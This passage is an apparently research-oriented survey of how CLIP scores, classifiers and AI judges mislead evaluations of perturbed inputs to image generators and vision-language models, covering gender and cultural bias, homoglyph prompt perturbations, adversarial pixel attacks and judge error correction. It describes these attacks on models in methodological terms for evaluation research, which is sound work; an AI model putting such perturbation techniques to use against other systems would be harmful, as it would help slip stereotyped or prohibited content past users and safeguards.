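To check that images are free of gore, it is better to score them against "blood" alone and treat a low score as good than to score them against "a hospital corridor with no blood". The longer text can give a bloody image the higher score. In an invented example, a clean image and a bloody one both have a cosine of 0.28 with "a hospital corridor", but the clean one has a cosine of 0.14 with "blood" and the bloody one 0.24. If the score for the whole text is close to the average of the two cosines, the clean image gets 0.21 and the bloody one 0.26, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the bloody image was safer.

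### The doctor and nurse test

Social bias in CLIP can change the score even when the match between image and prompt stays the same. In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) collected photos of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and scored every photo against both "doctor" and "nurse".

For "doctor", photos of men averaged 0.800 and photos of women 0.780, a gap of 0.02 in favour of men. For "nurse", men averaged 0.772 and women 0.833, a gap of 0.061 in favour of women. Both prompts used the same photos, so if the photos of men had been clearer, men should have scored higher on both prompts, not just "doctor". This control is imperfect because photos found online may also differ by gender in clothing or equipment. If more of the men wore white coats, the coats would explain part of the gap.

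To see what this does to a generator's score, let m be the average score for images of men, f the average for images of women, and p the share of images that show men. The generator's average score is then

S = p × m + (1 − p) × f

so a change in p changes S unless m and f are equal. The table applies this to three imaginary generators, using the averages from the photos.

| Generator | "Doctor" | "Nurse" | Average |
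|---|---|---|---|
| Only male doctors and only female nurses | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.817 |
| Equal numbers of men and women for both | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| Only female doctors and only male nurses | 0.780 | 0.772 | 0.776 |

Kuchlous and colleagues state that the fully stereotyped generator would score over 5% higher than a balanced one. Their own averages also favour the stereotyped generator, but by about 2.5%. Its lead is 5.2% only over the generator with the stereotypes reversed.

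The values are described as cosine similarities, but they probably include a rescaling, because 0.8 is about twice the highest raw cosines that Hessel and colleagues generally saw. If the raw cosines were multiplied by 2.5, as in CLIP-S, the gaps are 0.008 and 0.024 in raw cosine.

They also define a fair score as one that is "multiaccurate" with tolerance α, meaning that its average for each group is within α of that group's average true match. If men and women truly match the prompt equally well, the average scores of two generators with different gender mixes can differ by at most 2α. Assuming the men and women in these photos matched the prompts equally well, the gap of 0.061 for "nurse" means that α is at least 0.0305 for these photos.

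In a perturbation study, such a gap could make a change in gender balance look like a change in how well the images fit the prompt. Suppose a generator normally shows only women for "nurse", and a perturbed prompt makes it show equal numbers of men and women. The generator's CLIP score would fall from 0.833 to 0.803, although every image still shows a nurse. A perturbation that strengthened the stereotype would raise the score, and a researcher might report that the images fit the prompt better.

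### Two proposed corrections

Kuchlous and colleagues proposed two ways to remove the effect. The one that worked, subclass-score, compares each image with a version of the prompt for each group, such as "male doctor" and "female doctor". It keeps the higher score for each image and averages these scores over all the images. This removes the penalty that pictures of women received because "doctor" is closer to "male doctor" than to "female doctor" in CLIP's vector space. Subclass-score stayed roughly constant for both professions as the researchers varied the share of men in the photos.

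The other method, average-then-score, averages the vectors of all the images and then computes a single cosine with the prompt. It was meant to favour mixed sets, on the assumption that the vector for "doctor" lies somewhere between the images of men and the images of women. In practice the method was about as biased as the usual average. It can also give a perfect score to two images that each match the prompt only moderately. For example, with a prompt vector of (1, 0) and image vectors of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each image has a cosine of 0.6 with the prompt, but their average, (0.6, 0), points in the same direction as the prompt and has a cosine of 1.

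Subclass-score requires someone to choose the groups, which does not make sense for every prompt. Some bias also remains if images of women lie further from "female doctor" than images of men do from "male doctor", which may be the case. And the corrected score hardly responds to gender balance, so a researcher who wants to know whether a perturbation made the doctors more male still has to count the men and women in the images.

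### Where the bias comes from

Much of CLIP's gender bias follows how often women and men appear with particular words in its training data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image-text pairs. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the images that had the word in the caption and showed only one gender, and calculated the share that showed women. They compared this share with how much closer the word was to images of women than to images of men in a CLIP model trained on the same data.

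A straight line fitted to these points explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's bias, depending on which photos the researchers used to test it. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, trained on similar data, the figures were 64% and 63%. These are correlations across words, and the researchers did not retrain a model on altered data to see whether its bias changed. Their results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few concepts appeared often enough with people who were not white.

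If Stable Diffusion learns from web data to draw nurses as women, and CLIP learns the same association, the CLIP score will tend to favour the stereotyped images.

LAION-400M also links some groups with crime. Compared with their share of the whole dataset, men appeared 57% more often in images whose captions contained crime-related words, Black people 51% more often and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often. If a CLIP model learned these links, it could give images of some groups higher scores against a reference text such as "a criminal", whatever the people were doing. A perturbation that changed only the ethnicity of the people shown might then appear to have added criminal content. Girrbach and colleagues measured the links in the data but did not test for this effect on CLIP scores.

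Removing bias from CLIP is difficult because its two encoders have different biases. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) found a significant link between men and careers in the image vectors, while the text vectors had notable biases about science and race. Methods that corrected only the image vectors or only the text vectors often weakened the match between images and texts. A study that switches to a "debiased" CLIP should therefore check that the model still scores ordinary matches properly.

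### Whether the bias carries over to other tasks

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether a more biased CLIP leads to more biased systems built on it. They took ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, connected each to the same language model, and trained the combinations to caption images and answer questions about them. They then calculated 28 correlations between a measure of bias in the original CLIP and a measure of bias in the finished system. None was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

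With only ten models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But the researchers also found a plausible reason for the relationship to be weak. Training made the models' image representations more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.940 to 0.994, which would remove many of the original differences.

This result offers little reassurance about CLIP score, which uses CLIP without further training. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues cite earlier work by Ghate and others, which found that CLIP's biases did affect tasks that used the model unaltered. The doctor and nurse test also used CLIP unaltered.

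They also compared bias across 29 CLIP models and found that the ranking depended on the photos. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole set of photos had the highest bias on photos with guitars. A scoring model chosen for its low average bias may be a poor choice for the scenes in a perturbation study.

### Writing inside the image

CLIP learned from web images, many of which contain text, and it responds strongly to words in an image. *Scendi Score* (2024) shows that when images have words written across them, CLIP's vectors group the images mainly by those words rather than by what the pictures show.

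*TikZero* (2025), a paper on programs that draw scientific figures from captions, measures how the CLIP score changes when the text in a figure is scrambled. The researchers replaced each letter of the visible text with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, which made the words meaningless but left the drawings unchanged. For figures by the language model GPT-4o, the CLIP score, multiplied by 100, fell from 31.8 to 13.3, or 42% of its original value. Figures made by people kept 50.8% of their original score.

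AutomaTikZ v2 originally scored about 50% higher than the basic version of TikZero, but with scrambled text the two were level. Its lead had come mainly from copying more words from the caption into the figure. Human raters also judged that AutomaTikZ v2's figures matched their captions better, but by a smaller margin than the original scores implied. Scientific figures contain far more text than most pictures, and correct labels are part of a good figure, so some of the lost score was deserved. For a generator of photographic images, the effect should matter mostly when the image contains writing.

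*MetaLogic* listed stray text in images among the common errors after prompts were reworded. If the reference text is "a bloody wound", a picture of a sign with those words could score high without showing any injury, and a researcher would count it as graphic content. Writing in an image can also raise its score against the original prompt and hide the fact that the requested scene is missing. But researchers shouldn't discard every image with text, because a slur on a wall may be the harm they are looking for.

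Correcting CLIP scores for the effect of writing in images is still a research problem. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) looks for the components of CLIP that respond to text in an image and tests whether switching them off one at a time improves the model's recognition of the pictured object. Until such methods are routine, researchers can at least use people or text-recognition software to mark the images that contain writing, and report the scores for those images separately.

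### Images optimised for a high score

A CLIP score becomes less informative when a system adjusts its images to raise it. *FASTER* (2026), a paper on image editing, gives an example in which the request was to add sunglasses to a picture. Optimising the image for CLIP score raised the score from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. A different method added visible sunglasses but reached only 0.271.

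*FoCLIP* (Chen et al., 2025) shows that someone can deliberately raise an image's CLIP score for a chosen text by making small changes that leave the picture looking good. The paper also shows that this tampering can be detected, because the altered images react differently when their colour information changes.

Optimising for CLIP score can improve the images as well as the score. In *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a method that steers a generator towards a higher CLIP score also had the best VQAScore on all three generators tested. The images were not optimised for VQAScore, so this is reasonable evidence that they matched their prompts better. The two results may differ because the methods change the image in different ways, though they also used different tasks and generators.

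The problem arises in perturbation research when an attack or a defence uses CLIP to search for its inputs or adjust its outputs. A high CLIP score then partly shows that the search succeeded in raising the score. An attack might seem to have produced the prohibited content when the image's vector is only close to the description's. A defence tuned to lower the score against descriptions of harmful content might seem to have removed that content when it is still plainly visible. A better check is to use a metric that played no part in the optimisation, preferably one that does not rely on CLIP, and to have people look at a sample of the images.

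### Changing the encoder

"CLIP score" can refer to results from many different networks, and their raw values are not interchangeable. Alshehri and colleagues converted cosines into probabilities that an object is present with the formula

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−30 × (s − μ)))

where s is the cosine and μ is the value at which presence and absence are equally likely. They estimated μ as 0.22 for CLIP models and 0.05 for SigLIP 2, a newer encoder of the same general type. A cosine of 0.10 thus gives a probability of about 3% with CLIP and 82% with SigLIP 2. If one study scores its unperturbed images with SigLIP 2 and another scores its perturbed images with CLIP, the difference between their averages says nothing about the perturbation.

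Rescaling does not solve the whole problem, because encoders also differ in what they get right. Given a caption, SigLIP 2 placed the right photo among its top five 73.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% for CLIP ViT-B/32. But on a multiple-choice test of negation, which uses descriptions of what is absent from an image, SigLIP 2 scored 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while CLIP scored 39.3%.

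Even versions of CLIP that differ mainly in size can disagree. When Cipriano and colleagues tested pairs of vector graphics drawn for the same caption, ViT-L/14 ranked the two drawings as people did 72.8% of the time, and ViT-B/32 did so 69.4% of the time. This gap is small, but many of the CLIP-score differences that perturbation studies report are also small, and changing the encoder could remove or reverse such a difference.

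A researcher can guard against this by scoring all the images with one named encoder and repeating the comparison with an encoder from another family. If the two sets of scores change in different directions, the result depends on the choice of encoder. A change in the same direction is more convincing, although it can't rule out errors that the encoders share. All seven models that Gandhi and colleagues tested became less accurate on attributes as captions listed more of them, so two encoders may well miss the same altered detail.

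## CLIP-score differences in experiments with perturbed inputs

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues used a CLIP-score difference to measure cultural bias in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022). They altered prompts with homoglyphs, which are characters that look like letters from another script, such as the Greek capital alpha and the Latin A. The altered prompt reads the same to a person, but the two characters have different codes, so the text encoder receives a different input.

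When the researchers replaced one letter in a minor word of "A photo of an actress" with a Korean, Indian or Arabic look-alike, DALL-E 2 drew people with facial features, clothing and jewellery stereotypical of the corresponding culture. When they replaced the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek A, it drew traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures looked like Athens.

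### The Relative Bias measure

To measure the effect, Struppek and colleagues wrote three sets of ten prompts, named People, Buildings and Misc. Each prompt has a gap where an adjective could go, as in "A photo of a _ family", "A small _ town" and "Traditional _ food". They removed the gap for the unperturbed version and filled it with a look-alike character for the perturbed version. These runs therefore added a character, whereas the examples above replaced one.

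Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced ten images from each version of each prompt. The two versions shared their seeds (the numbers that fix the starting noise), so every perturbed image had an unperturbed partner that began from the same noise. One character and one set of prompts thus gave 100 pairs. The researchers scored both images of a pair against a reference text that names the culture, such as "A small Greek town", and averaged the relative rise:

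Relative Bias = (1/N) × Σ [S(x̃ᵢ, zᵢ) − S(xᵢ, zᵢ)] / S(xᵢ, zᵢ)

In this formula, xᵢ is the unperturbed image, x̃ᵢ its perturbed counterpart, zᵢ the reference text, S the cosine similarity and N the number of pairs. A pair whose similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.30 contributes 50%.

Of the five characters tested, the Greek one mainly changed buildings, the Korean and African ones had a strong effect on people, and the Arabic one changed all three sets. The Cyrillic character had a weaker but noticeable effect. All thirty prompts were short, and the researchers note that the effect can fade in longer ones.

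A further experiment supports the view that the characters caused the rise. Struppek and colleagues retrained the text encoder to treat the five look-alikes as their Latin counterparts, and Relative Bias then fell almost to zero. Image quality hardly changed, with the FID, a statistical distance between generated images and real photographs, rising from 17.05 to 17.22. Relative Bias therefore responds to the cause it was built to detect, but the experiment does not show whether it measures bias.

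### Matched seeds and the DALL-E 2 figures

The researchers also computed Relative Bias for DALL-E 2 but wrote that they could not measure it reliably. DALL-E 2's interface did not let users set a seed, so two runs of the same prompt could differ greatly in style and content. They had only four images per version, and generating enough to average out the randomness would have been expensive. The results pointed the same way as those for Stable Diffusion but varied much more.

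Suppose, as an invented example of how much seeds can matter, that the cosines for one prompt vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.03. With four images of each kind, generated from unrelated noise, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.021. With ten matched pairs whose cosines correlate at 0.8, it is about 0.006. A true rise of 0.03 would be easy to confuse with chance in the first case but clear in the second.

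### An encoder shared by generator and metric

Stable Diffusion 1.5 reads prompts with the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. Struppek and colleagues scored the images with a different model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (trained on the public dataset LAION-2B), to keep the metric independent of the generator.

A CLIP score may be misleadingly high if the same encoder guides the generator and scores its pictures. Suppose an encoder gives both a Greek character and pictures of any white houses vectors close to that of the word "Greek". A generator guided by this encoder may draw white houses when given the character. If the same encoder then scores the pictures, they will score high against "Greek", even if a person would place the houses in Spain. A second encoder is less likely to make the same association.

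The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the encoder used for scoring were not fully independent, since both learned from captioned web images and may share many associations. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which the researchers also tested, takes its text encoder from OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, the same model that computed the scores, so its figures are less reliable than those for version 1.5. Relative Bias was mostly smaller for version 2.1 but seemed larger for the Korean character.

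OpenAI's *GLIDE* (2021) compared two ways of steering an early text-to-image generator towards the prompt, one of which used CLIP. Steering with CLIP raised the CLIP score much more, but human raters found that the other method gave better images and a closer match to the prompt.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports an extreme case, in which faint pixel changes made photographs unrelated to a sentence score far higher against it than pictures Stable Diffusion drew from it. With CLIP ViT-B/32, the unaltered photographs averaged 0.142, the Stable Diffusion pictures 0.313, and the altered photographs 0.570. The changes were tuned on the same encoder that computed the scores, and a person would still have seen the original photographs. The vision-language model LLaVA was barely affected, since its descriptions of photographs altered in this way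 were hardly closer to the sentence than its descriptions of the originals.

### A test of the text encoder alone

Struppek and colleagues also ran a word-association test that involves no images. For Greek, they took ten Latin letters, ten Greek letters, seven Western words (such as "USA" and "Berlin") and seven Greek ones (such as "Athens" and "Crete"). For each word w they computed

s(w) = average cosine with the Latin letters − average cosine with the Greek letters

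The effect size is the average s of the Western words minus the average s of the Greek words, divided by the standard deviation of s over all fourteen words. The effect size cannot exceed 2 when the two lists are the same length.

For the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the effect size was 1.81 for Greek, close to the maximum, and ranged from 1.07 to 1.86 for the other four groups of characters. The p-value for Greek was 0.0003, about the lowest this test can produce, because there are only 3,432 ways to split fourteen words into two groups of seven. With a multilingual version of CLIP, the effect size for Greek was 0.11, and none of the five results was significant.

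This is good evidence that the association sits in the text encoder, because the test involves neither the image model nor an image score. The researchers suggest that multilingual training would also make the images more stable, but they tested only the vectors. The result does not show that the association is objectionable. Greek letters do occur in texts about Greece, and an encoder that had not picked this up would have learned less about language.

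### What a percentage rise means

Relative Bias divides each rise by the score of the unperturbed image, so the same rise can give different percentages. For example, if a perturbation raises the cosine by 0.03 in two experiments, the rise is 15% where the unperturbed images score 0.20 and 20% where they score 0.15. A researcher might conclude that the perturbation had a stronger effect in the second experiment, although the cosine rose by the same amount in both.

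Percentages suit quantities with a natural zero, such as weight, but a picture with nothing Greek about it can have a cosine above zero. Unrelated photographs scored about 0.14 in the ViT-B/32 test above. If we subtract 0.14 from every score in the example, the first rise becomes 50% (from 0.06 to 0.09) and the second 300% (from 0.01 to 0.04), even though the pictures are the same.

Averaging percentage changes adds a small upward error. If one pair goes from 0.15 to 0.20 and another from 0.20 to 0.15, the average cosine stays the same, but the average of +33% and −25% is about +4%. Random variation between images can therefore push Relative Bias slightly above zero, and the effect is larger without matched seeds.

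The rise in CLIP score would be more informative if the researcher also generated images from the explicit prompt "A small Greek town" and expressed the rise as a share of the gap between their score and that of the unperturbed images. If the unperturbed images score 0.20, the perturbed ones 0.23 and the explicit ones 0.26, the rise is half of the gap. Subtracting a constant from all the scores does not change this share.

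A CLIP-score difference of 0.03 is small enough to come from an error by CLIP. *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (2025) gives an example in which a wrong caption about "accidentally typing an email" scored 0.37 and the correct caption, about "reaching for the keys", scored 0.34. A language model had written the wrong caption to mislead CLIP, so such errors are probably rarer in ordinary prompts. Averaging over 100 pairs also removes many accidental errors, but not those that consistently favour the same kind of picture.

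### Looking more Greek and being stereotyped

A higher score against "A small Greek town" shows that the images look more like what the scoring encoder associates with Greek towns, but not that they are stereotyped, let alone harmful. A picture of an ordinary street in Athens and a postcard cliché with a ruined temple could both raise the score. The cliché may well raise it more, because CLIP's associations affect its scores, as they did for male and female doctors and nurses.

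The Misc set includes the prompt "A photo of the _ national flag", for which the image has to show some country's flag. For a similar prompt, DALL-E 2 tended to draw the US flag, but it drew Greek flags when the prompt contained a Greek character. That change would sharply raise the score against "Greek" without making the output any more biased.

Struppek and colleagues describe both good and bad uses of perturbed prompts. Someone could tamper with prompts so that pictures of farm workers always show people with dark skin, which would reinforce a racist stereotype without the user's knowledge. But the models favour Western and especially American culture by default, and a user could add a character from their own script to get pictures closer to their own culture. Both uses could have the same Relative Bias.

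It is also uncertain how well CLIP recognises a culture. *When Cultures Move* (2026), a study of generated video, compared CLIP-based scores with those of a vision-language model. The two correlated at 0.61 to 0.66 for the cultural relevance of people and at 0.40 to 0.71 for locations, but the correlation was near zero for relevance to the country overall. *CultureScore* (2026), also about video, compared CLIP score with human judgements of cultural faithfulness and found a correlation of −0.22 (p = 0.06), which is too weak to establish a negative relationship but does not support a positive one.

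Relative Bias probably works best when the reference text names something concrete, such as a building or a person's dress. It is less reliable for prompts such as "A depiction of _ culture".

### What can make a CLIP score fall

Many studies measure the CLIP score between images and the original prompt and check whether it drops. A drop can have several causes, most of them unrelated to harm. Chen and colleagues state that CLIP score is not a safety metric and use it only to check that an image keeps the intended meaning.

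A perturbed prompt may lower the CLIP score by changing the subject of the image without making it harmful. When Struppek and colleagues put a look-alike letter into the name in "Big Ben in the rain", DALL-E 2 drew harmless pictures of rainy places without Big Ben. The perturbation may also change the prompt's meaning, so that an image faithful to the new prompt scores low against the original. In *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), human evaluators looked for attacks that had succeeded only because the new prompt had a different meaning, and the researchers removed those cases. The study also used CLIP to select 600 prompts whose images seemed to match them poorly, but some of the images turned out to be faithful.

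A CLIP score may fall because the image has become worse, even though its subject has stayed the same. In the FoCLIP study, Chen et al. found that turning ordinary images grey lowered their CLIP scores by 8.5% on average, which would take a score of 0.30 to about 0.27. Damage can also raise the score. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) found that standard CLIP scores rose as noise was added to images, up to a noise level of 0.45 on the study's scale.

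A safety system may also have replaced some images with blank ones. In the *PATRONUS* results described earlier, black images scored about 0.15 to 0.16, roughly half the score of a good match, so a few blank images can noticeably lower an average.

The table gives four invented sets of 100 images. All images scored 0.30 before the perturbation.

| What the perturbation did | Images affected | Their new cosine | New average |
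|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered a filter that returns a blank image | 21 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Changed the subject to something harmless | 25 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Removed the colour | 100 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Added graphic injury to the requested scene | 100 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The average falls by 0.03 in every row, but only the last set contains harmful pictures, and in the first row the fall comes from a filter working as intended. A histogram of the scores would help a little, because only the first two sets have a separate cluster of low scores. To tell the last two sets apart, someone has to look at the pictures or use a judge built for that purpose. Researchers should at least count blank images separately and leave them out of the average.

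### Checking the measure against people

Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023) checked their automatic measure before using it in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*. They perturbed prompts to make Stable Diffusion draw one thing in place of another, such as a cabin instead of a backpack in a forest. Some images showed both things and others showed neither, so they sorted the images into three classes: those that matched only the target text, those that matched only the original text, and all the rest.

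Three volunteers labelled 200 images, and the majority label counted as correct. The volunteers agreed fairly well, with Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.66 and 0.78 for each pair. The table shows how often four models gave the same answer as the majority. The two-class version has one class for successful attacks and one for failed attacks.

| Model | Three classes | Two classes |
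|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 79% | 86% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 76% | 83% |
| CLIP | 62% | 70% |
| CLIP-336 | 60% | 68% |

The vision-language models InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 answered whether the image matched each text, while CLIP used a similarity threshold. CLIP performed worse even though the researchers chose the threshold that gave it the best F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). They used InstructBLIP for the rest of the study.

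The judge's 14% error rate still limits what the results can show. One version of the attack succeeded in 26.4% of 1,000 attempts and another in 24.4%. Even with a perfect judge, that gap is only about one standard error if we treat the attempts as independent. The main finding is much more reliable. Attempts to turn a swan on a lake into a horse failed all ten times, while the reverse succeeded nine times out of ten. Judging errors could produce such a gap only if the judge consistently failed to recognise one of the animals.

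*Tuning Just Enough* similarly uses a question-answering model to check whether the target phrase is present in the image. Both studies measure whether the attacker's chosen content appears, so their success rates indicate harm only if that content is harmful.

### Scoring a model's text replies

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* also uses CLIP, in this case to score models that take in an image and reply in text. The researchers showed these models altered photographs and asked what the pictures contained. They had chosen a target sentence for each photograph at random from a set of captions, and they computed the cosine similarity between the reply and the target using only CLIP's text encoder.

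Even unrelated English sentences have a fairly high cosine similarity. Averaged over five encoders, replies to unaltered photographs scored between 0.39 and 0.46 against unrelated target texts. The strongest attack raised the score from 0.39 to 0.54 for LLaVA and from 0.45 to 0.85 for BLIP. Without the baseline, a reader might think a score of 0.54 meant that the reply was half right.

The choice of encoder could hide the effect altogether. LLaVA's replies to unaltered photographs scored 0.437 with ViT-B/32, and its replies under the strongest attack scored 0.448 with ViT-L/14. The attack also used CLIP text similarity to search for its images, so the metric was not independent of the attack.

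*MAA* (2025) also used CLIP to score replies, but compared the reply to an altered image with replies to the unaltered one, so a low score meant a successful attack. Some of the drop in score may occur because models can word their replies differently each time. *Robust CLIP* (2024), a study of defences, instead used CIDEr, which measures how closely a reply resembles captions written by people. This shows how much an attack has damaged the description, but not whether the new description is offensive.

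More recent studies tend to use keywords and a language model as judge. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) labelled each target image with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and had GPT-4o check which of them a reply contained. They also had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, the similarity between descriptions of the altered image and the target image, and counted a rating above 0.3 as a success.

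For the same attack on GPT-4o, the success rate was 95% by the similarity rule. By keyword matching, it was 82% if at least a quarter of the keywords had to match, 54% if at least half had to, and 13% if all had to.

A threshold of 0.3 is lenient. On the judge's scale in *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 mean that two descriptions share a general theme but differ in content. That study requires at least 0.5, while *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) uses 0.3 together with three keywords, so the two would report different success rates for identical replies.

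*Beyond Random Starts* also tested whether the choice of judge affects the results. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra rated 36,000 pairs of descriptions. Their ratings correlated at 0.937, but GPT-6.1 Terra's were 0.116 higher on average. A pair rated 0.45 by Qwen3.8-27B might therefore get about 0.57 from GPT-6.1 Terra and count as a success. To account for this, the researchers compared attacks over a range of thresholds with both judges.

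*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports keyword matches as a check that does not depend on a judge's ratings. In the two other studies that count keywords, a language model decides whether a keyword is present or implied, so the counts still depend on a judge. *VisInject* (2026) separately measures whether the attack changed the reply and whether the attacker's content appeared in it, two outcomes that a single similarity score can confuse. It counts a reply as affected if its wording differs enough from the reply to the clean image, so a reply that is vague or describes the wrong animal can count as affected without containing the attacker's content.

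### Counting what the images show

*Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) surveys how researchers label generated images by gender to count them. Some apply a classifier to faces, and some ask a vision-language model about the person's gender. Others use CLIP to test whether an image is closer to "a photo of a woman" or "a photo of a man". Of the 22 evaluations in the survey, four used CLIP this way and only two had people label the images.

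A common metric for the resulting shares is their mean absolute deviation from equal shares. If 80% of the pictures show men and 20% show women, each share is 30 percentage points from 50%, so the mean absolute deviation is 0.3.

A count is easier to interpret than Relative Bias because it has a natural zero and a clear unit. A reader can see what changed from "Traditional dress appears in 60 of 100 pictures, up from 5", but not from "Relative Bias is 15%". However, someone has to choose the attributes in advance, and a count will miss any change they did not think of. Most studies of gender also use only two categories and assign them by appearance. A shift in the count is not necessarily harmful, since it may bring the pictures closer to the benchmark.

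Labelling errors also affect the count. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. They then compared the true shares with those from automatic classifiers. A gender classifier with about 97% accuracy misstated the share by 4.98% of its true value. Across the face generators, the error ranged from 4.98% to 17.13%. With CLIP as the classifier for Stable Diffusion, it ranged from 1.49% to 9.14%. Some earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 2.35% or less, smaller than every error for the face generators.

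The error arises because mistakes in the two directions do not cancel. If p is the true share of women, a the accuracy on women and b the accuracy on men, the expected measured share is

m = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Suppose p is 0.64, a is 0.95 and b is 0.99. The measured share is 0.64 × 0.95 + 0.36 × 0.01, or about 0.612, which is 4.4% too low. Anyone who knows a and b can solve for the true share:

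p = (m − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

This gives (0.6116 − 0.01) / 0.94, or 0.64. Teo and colleagues based a correction on this model of classifier errors, which reduced the 4.98% error to 0.62% and the 9.14% error to 0.05%.

For perturbed inputs, the relevant quantity is the change in the share. If the classifier is equally accurate on both sets of images, the measured change is the true change times (a + b − 1), or 94% of it in this example, a minor distortion. A perturbation that changes the classifier's accuracy is a more serious problem. If a new art style or unfamiliar clothing lowers the accuracy on women from 0.95 to 0.85, the measured share drops from about 61% to 55%, although the generator produces as many images of women as before. Researchers can guard against this by having people label a sample of both the perturbed and unperturbed images.

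A study also needs a harmless rewording as a control. Teo and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's gender balance differed markedly between prompts with almost the same meaning, such as requests for the face of "a person", "one person" or "an individual". If a harmless rewording shifts the balance by ten percentage points, a similar shift after a perturbation is no evidence that the perturbation introduced a bias of its own.

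## How a flagged fraction relates to the true rate of harm

Classifier errors distort a count of harmful images just as they distort a count of men and women. The flagged fraction, the share of outputs that a judge labels harmful, can therefore differ a good deal from the share that are actually harmful. Researchers who know the judge's error rates can correct for the difference, but experiments with perturbed inputs often break the conditions that the correction requires. The judge's errors also affect attack success rates and defence rates, which depend as well on how many tries researchers allow and what they count as a successful defence.

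### The error formula

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Let a be the true rate of harm. Correctly flagged outputs then make up TPR × a of the total and false alarms make up FPR × (1 − a), so

expected flagged fraction = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula for attacks on language models, but it applies equally to models that output images.

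Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are harmful and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful images and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. The flagged fraction is 18%, almost twice the true rate of 10%. Half of the flagged images are harmless, even though the judge is right 90% of the time.

If a defence prevented all harm, this judge would still flag 10% of outputs, so the measured defence rate would be 90%. Measured differences are also smaller than true ones. If a defence lowers the true rate from 50% to 10%, the flagged fraction falls from 50% to 18%, so an 80% reduction is measured as 64%.

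The flagged fraction can also be too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the threshold at which the error changes direction. Applied to harm, the flagged fraction is too high when the true rate a is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when a is above it. The threshold is 0.5 for the judge in the example, and 0.75 for a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. A well-defended system rarely produces harm, so its flagged fraction will usually be too high.

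The true rate depends on how harm is defined and which requests are used. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities, from a published set of 160, and compared them with OpenAI's usage policy. Complying would clearly break the policy for only one prompt, while it was borderline for seven and clearly allowed for two. Correcting the judge's errors does not help with such prompts if the study's definition of harm is wrong.

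### Equal harm, different scores

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look more harmful. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the outputs from each system are harmful and the judge is right about 80% of them, but it is expected to flag 46% of system A's outputs and 60% of system B's. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for A, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 for B. The table shows the expected counts for 100 outputs from each system.

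| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| All outputs flagged | 46 | 60 |

The judge makes 20 errors on each system, with 12 misses and 8 false alarms on A, and 5 misses and 15 false alarms on B. A larger sample would make the gap of 14 percentage points look more certain but would not remove it.

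Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in practice. In one earlier study, two automatic judges often mistook a harmless kind of reply by the language model Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%, reversing which model appeared more vulnerable.

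A defence can also change the judge's error rates. Suppose half of a generator's images are harmful and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. A defence then blurs the images slightly, so that people still recognise the harmful content but the judge's TPR drops to 0.5. The flagged fraction falls from 50% to 30%, and a researcher might report that the defence removed two-fifths of the harm, even though half of the images are still harmful.

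### Recovering the true rate

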